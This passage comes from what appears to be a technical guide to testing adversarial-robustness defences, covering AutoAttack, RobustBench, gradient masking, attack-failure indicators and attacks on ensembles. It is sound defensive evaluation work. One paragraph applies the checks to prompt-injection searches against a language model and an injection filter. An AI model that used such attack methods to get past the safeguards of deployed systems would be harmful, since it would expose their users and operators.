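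- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress slows it halves them and goes back to the best point so far.
- APGD with the DLR loss uses the same search with a different loss, and aims at each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It uses gradients too, but it often works on models where gradient masking defeats other attacks.
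- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, judging by the model's scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". If z_y is the logit of the true label, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits, then

DLR = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

Suppose the logits are 8, 5 and 2, and the first label is correct. The loss is −3/6, or −0.5. If a developer multiplies all the logits by 100, the model's labels and this loss stay the same, but the gradient of cross-entropy falls almost to zero.

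Croce and Hein call AutoAttack "parameter-free" because the user has nothing to tune. Its settings, such as 100 steps for each run of a gradient attack, are the same for every model and dataset. A developer therefore cannot weaken the attack by choosing bad settings, and readers can compare results from different papers. The drawback is that AutoAttack is not tailored to how a particular defence works.

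Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, all without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for every model but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation.

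The table shows why the attacks need to differ. It gives the accuracy (in %) of five of the models under each attack. The last two rows are models by Wang and Zhang and by Pang and colleagues.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
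| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 | 58.6 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

On k-Winners-Take-All, a defence designed to destroy gradients, FAB never fooled the model, and the attack that does not use gradients worked best. On the last model, changing the loss reduced accuracy from 89.5% to zero. Across all 49 models, APGD with the DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the other three attacks was at least 59 points behind on some model.

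Combining attacks helps less when they are alike. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the per-input worst case over four attacks, three of which are variants of projected gradient descent with 1, 20 and 100 steps. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 49.8% under the strongest of the four, 49.3% under all four combined, and 48.2% under AutoAttack.

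Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and the results for k-Winners-Take-All support treating it as only a minimum. AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy to 18.5%, which was enough to refute the original claim, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the defence reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a similar network.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test published models with AutoAttack and also accept results from adaptive attacks. They rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

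On the main CIFAR-10 list, with a limit of 8/255, the leader in April 2026 was a 2024 model trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The best model in the 2020 re-test classified 59.5% correctly under attack, so the record rose by about 14 points in four years.

MeanSparse, the second-place model, shows why adaptive results matter even at the top of the list. It is the leading model with an extra operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. Its RobustBench accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would put it first. An adaptive attack that uses BPDA to get past the extra operation lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's accuracy. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, MeanSparse likewise fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original model's 42.66%.

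In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 186 robust models in four of the leaderboard's lists. He judges robustness by the AutoAttack column, so he names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model. He finds no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024, which may mean progress has slowed or only that fewer researchers submit their models.

Scores are comparable only if researchers run the whole test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is small but larger than some of the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

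### Where a standard set fails

RobustBench accepts a defence only if its gradients are generally not zero, it makes no random choices, and it runs no optimisation when it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues say that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules also exclude defences that standard AutoAttack cannot test properly.

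#### Randomised defences

If a defence makes random choices, the same altered image can fool it on one attempt and not on the next, which makes a simple worst-case score misleading. Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the image has been altered. If a tester runs 20 attacks and scores each on a single attempt, the probability that at least one appears to succeed is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

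The remedy is to average over the random choices first and take the minimum afterwards:

min over a in A of P_r[ the model is correct on attack a's version of x ]

Croce and Hein estimated this from five runs when they tested six randomised models, three of them at two limits. Where the randomness had much effect, they also averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, because it stops so close to the boundary between two labels that a little randomness can restore the correct label. In all nine tests, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and one model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.9%. If a real attacker can resubmit the same image until it works, even the average overstates the model's robustness, and the threat model should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

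Averaging gradients can fail against defences that pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. If the gradients of two classifiers point in opposite directions, their average may lead to an image that fools neither, even though an attacker could easily fool one of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proves that the usual adaptive version of projected gradient descent makes these defences look more robust than they are, and presents an attack that succeeds where it fails. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, also found that existing attacks did not suit such mixtures of classifiers.

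#### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences adjust the model or clean the image for each input. If the tester attacks the model as it was before the adjustment, the attack may fail only because the model has since changed. The attack has to include the adjustment in every step, which is slow, and compute gradients through the whole process.

Diffusion purification, a prominent example, adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Kassis and colleagues found earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws. With both errors corrected, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies.

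#### Dummy classes

A newer kind of defence follows all three of RobustBench's rules, yet AutoAttack still overestimates its robustness. It adds a "dummy" label for each real one and trains the classifier to put adversarial examples in the dummy class for their true label. If the model predicts "dummy dog", the system reports "dog".

An attack that only tries to make some other label score higher than "dog" will usually raise the score for "dummy dog", because the developers trained the model to respond that way. The invented scores below show this.

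| Image | Dog | Dummy dog | Cat | Dummy cat | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Dog |
| After a standard attack | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Dog |
| After an adaptive attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Cat |

The standard attack ranks the second row above the third because the highest-scoring other label leads "dog" by 3 points in the second row and by only 2 in the third. But the attacker succeeds only in the third row, because a wrong label has to beat both "dog" and "dummy dog".

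*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into the attack's loss. At each step, the attack lowers the scores of both the true label and its dummy, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. The researchers limited perturbations to 8/255 and tested three versions of the defence, which add dummy classes to different forms of adversarial training.

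| Version | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.5% | 25.2% | 10.6% |
| MART | 50.2% | 39.8% | 27.4% | 17.3% |
| Consistency training | 57.2% | 31.3% | 25.7% | 14.2% |

The adaptive attack used 1,000 steps, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack. On the first version, a simpler form of the adaptive attack beat AutoAttack's final result after three steps. The dummy classes may even have made the networks less robust. The weakest adversarially trained 18-layer network in RobustBench's collection keeps 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which is more than any dummy-class network of similar size kept under the adaptive attack.

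#### Detectors

AutoAttack is also a poor test of a system that includes a detector. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that a simple detector based on image frequencies caught nearly all of AutoAttack's images, and that other attacks did better once the detector was in place. The paper concludes that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong. This objection matters little when the claim concerns only the classifier, but evaluating a detector requires attacks designed to avoid it.

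### Choosing attacks for a fixed number of queries

AutoAttack tests one limit at a time, and the user cannot trade accuracy for cost. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose sets of attacks that address both problems. Each attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model. If d_a(x) is the size of the change that attack a finds for image x, the worst case is

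d(x) = min over a in A of d_a(x)

and robust accuracy at any limit ε is the share of images for which d(x) is greater than ε. If the best attack fools an image with a change of 5/255, the image counts as safe at 4/255 but not at 8/255. One set of runs therefore gives accuracy at every limit, as a curve.

Each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one query, and the budget is 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. A program starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack lowers the curve most per extra query. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries, since running them longer rarely finds a smaller change. Each larger set of attacks contains the smaller one, so a tester can start with a smaller set and continue later.

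Scionis and colleagues chose the sets using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table shows on how many of those 13 models the largest set did at least as well as AutoAttack. The ℓ1 measure adds up the changes to all pixels, ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

| Measure of change | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual limit |
|---|---|---|
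| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

The new sets are clearly better for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ at the usual limit, which most published claims are about, AutoAttack is still better by 0.2 points on average, and it never needed more than 6,700 queries per image. The comparison over the whole curve is less exact because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten limits.

A more serious weakness is that every attack in the new sets relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients. For an unfamiliar defence, a tester could use the sets alongside AutoAttack but should not drop Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

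The curves are useful in any case, because how models rank often depends on the limit. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the limit changed. One model has 70% accuracy at the usual limit and another has 59%, but the second is more accurate at larger limits. If a paper reports results at only one limit, readers cannot rule out that the developers chose it to suit their model.

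Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to reject a weak defence early. If its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the curve of an established defence after 12,000, more queries can only lower it further. This is a sound way to save computing time, but it does not prove that the established defence is more robust, since a better attack might lower its curve too.

### Several kinds of change

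A model that withstands one kind of change to its inputs may be vulnerable to another. If a developer claims robustness to several kinds, an input counts as safe only if every attack of every kind fails on it.

The next table uses CIFAR-10 results from Scionis and colleagues' largest attack sets, with perturbation limits of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The last column gives the lowest of the three accuracies. Accuracy in the per-input worst case over all three kinds of attack cannot be higher than that and may be much lower.

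| Kind of change used in training | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Average | Worst case is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 45.7% | 7.8% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.9% | 43.6% |

The first and third models have nearly the same average, but an attacker who can choose the kind of change will beat the first on at least 92% of images. The models differ in architecture and training data, so the table does not show which kind of training is best. But the ℓ1 result is typical of training on ℓ∞ alone. *Mind the box* (2021), which extends AutoAttack to ℓ1, tested another such model and found that its accuracy under ℓ1 attack was 4.9%.

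Talluri measured a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness on leading models. He also cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, who ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. That result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, so a report should list the attack types and their maximum strengths along with the score.

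Some developers also claim that a defence will generalise to kinds of change it was not trained on. The ℓ∞ model in the table did well on ℓ2 and very badly on ℓ1, so success on one unfamiliar kind of change is weak evidence of success on another. Adversarially trained models can also do worse than ordinary ones on changes that nobody designed as attacks. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, though.

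To test such a claim fairly, someone other than the developers should choose the kinds of change and keep them secret until the defence is finished. Once the developers adjust the model after seeing the results, those kinds of change no longer count as unseen.

### When nobody can list all the strong attacks

Testers can't run every attack because researchers keep inventing new ones, but they can instead run at least one strong attack from each family that the threat model allows. For an image classifier with white-box access, these are gradient attacks with at least two different losses, a search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, an attack that uses only queries, and adversarial examples transferred from other models. For a language model, the four families described earlier are gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. A thousand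 jailbreaks written from one template belong to one family and may all fail for the same reason.

The set also needs at least one adaptive attack, designed for the defence being tested. The tester can then keep adding attacks until new ones stop breaking inputs that the earlier ones failed to break.

This stopping rule can fail badly without the adaptive attack. On the first dummy-class model, accuracy was 63% under projected gradient descent, 73% under a Carlini–Wagner attack and 59% under AutoAttack. A tester who kept adding similar attacks might well have seen the worst-case accuracy settle just below 59% and stopped there, although the adaptive attack reduced accuracy to about half that.

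The last few attacks added to the set should differ from those already in it, and the tester should confirm that each one works, for example by checking that its search has converged. If the adaptive attack breaks many inputs that the standard attacks missed, the tester has found a new weakness and should try several variants of that attack before stopping. The standard attacks are still worth keeping because they may break a few inputs that the adaptive one missed.

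## Checking that a failed attack was a working attack

A tester can often tell a broken attack from a strong defence by the pattern of results, because some patterns are impossible if the attack works properly. For example, an attack should never do worse when it is allowed to change the input more.

### Five signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding or spoiling the gradients an attack follows.

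| Sign | Why a sound attack would not show it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step one | More steps allow a better search | The longer search is stuck, or its step size is wrong |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | The gradients are misleading |
| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class | The attack does not work on this defence |
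| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Following a useful gradient beats guessing | The gradients point the wrong way or are zero |
| A larger limit does not raise success | Every change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed | The search is failing, whatever the limit |

The third and fifth signs are easy to see on a graph of accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the graph until accuracy reaches zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, accuracy should be no better than guessing once the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every image the same plain grey.

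The defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at that limit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that its accuracy never reached zero as the limit grew, which led them to the unstable arithmetic described earlier. The defence's developers had thought their graph ruled out gradient masking, because accuracy fell rapidly. On a speech dataset, Carlini notes, Sabre's reported accuracy even rose, from 84% without an attack to 96% under a 20-step attack.

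Checking for the second and fourth signs requires comparing the attacks image by image, because a gradient attack may do better on average and still miss some images that a black-box attack breaks. Those images are a good place to look for the fault. For random search, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.

The second sign can also be missing because the black-box attack is weak too, as happened in the original tests of k-Winners-Take-All. Randomised defences often stop black-box attacks that rely on queries, so a poor result from such an attack does not show that they are robust.

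### Practical checks

The easiest check is to run the attack on the same model with the defence removed, where it should nearly always succeed. If it doesn't, either the attack is broken or something else in the model is blocking it. For a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest first holding the random choices constant. Once the attack works without randomness, the tester can gradually restore it and see whether the attack succeeds less often.

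The tester should next check whether the search ran for long enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and seeing whether more attacks succeed. When changes to ordinary photographs are limited to 8/255, white-box attacks usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. The tester should also vary the step size and repeat the attack from about ten random starting points. If any of these adjustments lowers accuracy, the original figure was too high.

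A plot of the loss at each step helps explain why an attack failed. The loss should mostly rise and then level off. If it never changes, the gradient is probably zero. If it swings up and down, the step size may be too large or the model's output may be full of small jumps. If it is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps.

A good loss curve shows that the search worked, but it doesn't measure the model's robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were trained adversarially, with limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average losses ended close together, at 0.39 and 0.44, but their accuracy at a limit of 0.2 was 8% and 68%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones.

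That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves came from attacks with a limit of 0.1, where the two networks have 73% and 75% accuracy and similar curves would be expected. The study's results on gradient direction are more convincing. On a scale where 1 means that successive gradients point the same way, the networks averaged 0.76 and 0.20 at the first step, despite their similar accuracy at that limit. Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed was the most informative measure. It clearly distinguishes the third network, which had ordinary training and usually failed after one step, but the other two differed little in robustness at a limit of 0.1, so there was little difference to detect.

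The tester should also save every input the attack produces, including the failures, and run them all through the deployed code. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to supply a one-line script that runs the complete defence on a given input, because evaluation code is often written for speed and may differ from the complete defence. The labels from this run should match those recorded during the attack. If a recorded success no longer works, the attack may have targeted a different version of the model, or rounding may have removed the change when the image was saved. If a recorded failure now fools the model, the evaluation missed a successful attack.

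Most of these checks carry over to language models. An adaptive search should do at least as well as a published list of jailbreaks, and a larger query budget should not reduce its success. The attack should also work on the undefended model, but the static attacks on GPT-5 Mini described earlier did not. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against that model 75% of the time with no defence and 81% of the time with the Protect AI filter. A filter can only block inputs, so any injection that gets past it should also work without it. The search therefore probably missed some injections that work on the undefended model, and small differences between the defences in that test mean little.

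### From a suspicious table to the fault

The ensemble diversity defence shows how a tester can find a fault from published results. Its developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that should spoil gradients, but they noticed two odd results in the paper.

At a limit of 0.02, the defence had 30.4% accuracy, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. That would have been a remarkable achievement, yet the text did not mention it. The basic iterative method (BIM) also tended to outperform PGD. The attacks differ mainly in that BIM starts from the original image and PGD from a random point within the limit. A random start normally either helps or makes no difference.

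Both attacks used 10 steps, each a tenth of the 0.01 limit, so they could move a pixel by at most 0.01 in total. This is just enough to get from the original value to the edge of the permitted range. Suppose the best change to some pixel is +0.01. BIM starts at the original value, so it can reach +0.01 if every step goes the right way. PGD starts at a random point in the range, and if it starts at −0.006, it can get no further than +0.004. About half of all pixels start on the wrong side of the original value, so PGD could not make the best change to them even with perfect gradients. This probably explains why BIM did better.

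The obvious fix is to let the attack move further. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. More steps then made no difference, so the attack passed the usual convergence check, but this showed only that this version of PGD could do no better from one starting point. Three random starts reduced accuracy to 7%, one run of a different kind of attack reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining images reduced it to 0%.

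### Six indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns many of these checks into measurements that a program can make during an attack.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | BPDA, or more stable arithmetic |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by at least 10% on average | EOT |
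| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used in the attack but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

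Two of the indicators need a formula. To measure instability, the program takes 100 random points very close to the image and compares their losses, L₁ to L₁₀₀, with the loss L₀ at the image itself:

V = min( (1/100) · Σ |(L₀ − L_i) / L₀| , 1 )

The indicator triggers if V is at least 0.1. In the experiments, V averaged 0.4 or more for the two defences with noisy outputs and about 0.03 or less for the other models, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

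For incomplete optimisation, let B_t be the best loss the attack has found by step t. For an attack with n steps that tries to raise the loss,

D = (B_n − B_(n−10)) / (B_n − B_0)

and the indicator triggers if D is at least 0.01. If the best loss rose from 0.2 to 2.2 over 50 steps and had reached 1.9 by step 40, D is 0.3/2.0, or 15%, and the attack should run for longer. A 10-step attack that makes any progress always triggers this indicator, because its last 10 steps are the whole attack. That is harsh but sensible, since so few steps are rarely enough.

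The order of the checks saves computing time. The tester first looks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images, because either problem would make a full attack pointless. After fixing any such problems, the tester runs the attack and checks the next three indicators. If the attack still fails and none of the three has triggered, the tester tries it without a limit.

Pintor and colleagues recreated the evaluations of seven defences, with 100 images for each, and repaired the attacks as the indicators suggested.

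| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
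| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Weakness into a Strength, one detector | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an extra masking layer | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

Most of these defences were already known to be broken, so the table does not show how often the indicators would catch an unknown fault. The exception is deep neural rejection, which adds a "reject" class to the classifier and had not been broken before. No indicator triggered for two evaluations that the researchers considered sound. Two indicators were still active on k-Winners-Take-All after the repairs, correctly, because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy under attack to almost 0%.

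The last indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran the two main gradient attacks from AutoAttack on six recent models. For every model, both attacks failed on at least two of the ten images tried, even with no limit on the change, and the researchers call all six evaluations unreliable. Five of the models had accuracy between 47% and 65% at 8/255, which is plausible for adversarial training, and a problem with the attacks far outside that limit may not affect them much within it. The sixth model's result deserves much more suspicion, because its accuracy was 90%, well above even the 2026 record of about 74%, and the unlimited attacks failed on all ten images.

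### Planting a known weakness

A more direct way to test an attack is to give it a model that is certain to have an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by replacing the last layer of the defended network. They repeat these steps for each test image x:

1. Generate 999 random images well inside the permitted limit ε, and usually one exactly at the limit. The image at the limit will be the planted adversarial example.
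2. Run all of them, and x itself, through every layer of the network except the last. Call this part of the network f*.
3. Train a new last layer g to output 0 for x and the inner images, and 1 for the planted one. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, h(x) = g(f*(x)), and record whether it finds any permitted image that h labels 1.

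The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. Whatever spoiled the gradients in the original defence will usually spoil them in the test too, because the rest of the network is unchanged.

The test is too easy if the new last layer labels a large region as 1, because even a poor attack will find that region. The researchers therefore also try about as many random images as the attack makes queries. A sound attack should do much better than this random search. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If it never does, or if random search does about as well, the attack has failed the test.

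A defence with a detector needs two tests. In the first, the planted example must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass, because the detector might rarely reject anything in this artificial setting. In the second, the attack must instead find an example that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector will tend to fail at least one of the two.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11. Two of those 11 defences had not been broken before. One was a form of adversarial training by Sarkar and colleagues. Its attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted weakness 96% of the time. Some of the model's layers adjust to the images they process during training. Because of a coding mistake, the developers had not frozen these layers, so the model kept changing during the attack.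 Freezing them and raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0. The same changes lowered the defence's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to 1% or less.

The other was a detector called ML-LOO. The original attack was not designed to evade the detector, and it scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of ordinary images scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

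The two evaluations that passed the planted-weakness test were also flawed. For the first, random search succeeded over 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the second, the developers of EMPIR, the defence in which three models vote, used a sound attack but set it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this flaw because the new classifier always labels the original image correctly.

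All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the study is better evidence that the test fails bad attacks than that it passes good ones. The improved attacks passed in nine cases. In the other four, they failed the test even though they broke the real defence, probably because a still stronger attack exists. An attack that has already broken a defence doesn't need to pass the test, but a tester who reports that an attack failed to break one should include the attack's test score.

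### Faults in attack libraries

Many researchers take attacks from public libraries, and some of those attacks contain errors. Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the recreated test of k-Winners-Take-All, the fault hid successful attacks on 23% of images.

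*AttackBench* (2024) compares 102 implementations of gradient attacks, each with a budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scores each by how close its changes come to the smallest that any of the attacks found, with 100% as a perfect score. On CIFAR-10, with size measured as the sum of all pixel changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% and the ART version 26%. More restarts usually make an attack stronger, but the ART version made five random starts instead of one and used up its fixed budget before it could search for smaller changes.

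The original code is not always the better choice. On ImageNet, with the largest change to any pixel as the measure, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version, which used a different default loss, scored 97%. The benchmark also exposed attacks that barely worked. For example, Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack fooled CIFAR-10 models only 38% to 43% of the time, even with no limit on the change. This is the third sign of gradient masking, but here the cause was a faulty attack.

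In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame such problems partly on library developers who rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. They also criticise comparisons that give one attack more computation than another. A tester can guard against both problems by naming the library and its version, counting queries instead of steps, and first running the attack on a model whose accuracy under that attack is well known.

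### What passing every check leaves unproved

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. Researchers have nonetheless used the five signs as a test that a defence can pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, and its developers had reported none of the five signs.

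Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 classes of ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, one version had 60.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the same kind of network without noise. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had made the network less robust, and the five signs did not reveal this because the original attacks, though weakened, otherwise behaved normally.

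An attack with an inconsistent loss, such as the original attack on asymmetrical adversarial training, can also pass the convergence checks with a perfect-looking loss curve.

Standard attacks can have this problem too. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and follows it by running AutoAttack at several limits. This is a reasonable way to measure an ordinary classifier, but AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of k-Winners-Take-All and the dummy-class defences described earlier. Even if every check passes, an attack based on a different idea may lower the measured accuracy.

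## Attacking a combined defence as one system

Developers often respond to a weak defence by adding another, hoping that an attack that gets past one will fail against the next.

Combining defences works very well if they fail independently. If three detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and the system rejects any input that at least one of them flags, it misses only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attacks. Similarly, if 21 classifiers are each wrong on 20% of inputs, a majority vote will be wrong on only about 0.1%.

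### The case for many weak members

*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) builds combined defences from 72 classifiers for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. Each classifier was trained on images altered in one way, such as rotation, compression or noise removal. The defences take a vote among the classifiers or average their outputs.

Most members of Meng and colleagues' ensemble are weak on their own. Against one attack on CIFAR-100, a member picked at random got 52.25% of the images wrong, and more than 69% of the members did worse than an adversarially trained model, which got 50.4% wrong. Averaging the logits of all 22 members lowered the error rate to 34.64%. Adding members also made bad combinations rarer. Meng and colleagues drew five random sets of members at each size and tested them on images from a Carlini–Wagner attack. The worst set's error rate fell from 50% with two members to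 26% with 14.

They measure diversity by how little the members' successes overlap. If S_i is the set of attacked images that member i gets right, diversity is

ψ = min over i of |S_i| − |S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ … ∩ S_K|

For example, if the weakest member gets 80 images right and the members all agree on the correct answer for only 50, ψ is 30. A high value means that each member is fairly good and they fail on different images.

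Other developers train the members to differ. The ensemble diversity defence described earlier trains its members to minimise

Σ_m ℓ(f_m(x), y) − α · H(f(x)) − β · V²

The first term is the members' ordinary loss. H is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. V measures how much the members' probabilities for the wrong labels differ. To calculate it, the developer removes the true label's probability from each member's output, scales the remaining vector to length 1, and computes the volume that the members' vectors span. Suppose two members classify a photograph of a dog, and the only other labels are cat and bird. If one member gives all its remaining probability to cat and the other gives it all to bird, V² is 1. If both give it all to cat, V² is 0. The developer hopes that a change to the image that pushes one member towards "cat" will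 not push the other the same way.

### Finding one input that fools every member

The calculation for independent members treats the attacked inputs as fixed. ATHENA's figures above have the same limitation, because the attacker made those images against an undefended model without knowing that a defence existed. An attacker who knows about all the members can look for an input that fools every one of them. If A_j is the set of permitted inputs that fool member j, and any member can reject an input, the attacker needs a single point in

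A_1 ∩ A_2 ∩ … ∩ A_J

Two members may fail on largely different inputs and still have some failures in common.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combined defences. They took 100 test images from each dataset, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and looked for the smallest change to each remaining image that would get past the whole defence. They got past it on every remaining image.

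*Feature squeezing* runs a classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It flags the image if the predicted probabilities differ too much between any two versions. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so combining them was reasonable. The developers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against simple static attacks. To attack the combined defence, He and colleagues searched for adversarial images using the gradients of the original and smoothed versions together. Reducing the colours involves rounding, which destroys the gradient, so they left that version out of the search but included it when checking whether an image passed the detector.

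The *specialists* ensemble for MNIST has one classifier that knows all ten digits and 20 that each know only some of them. The system trusts a label when all the classifiers that know it agree. He and colleagues chose a random wrong label t for each image and minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ_j J(F_j(x′), t)

where J measures how far classifier F_j is from answering t, and the sum covers every classifier that knows t. They made all of these classifiers agree on the wrong label.

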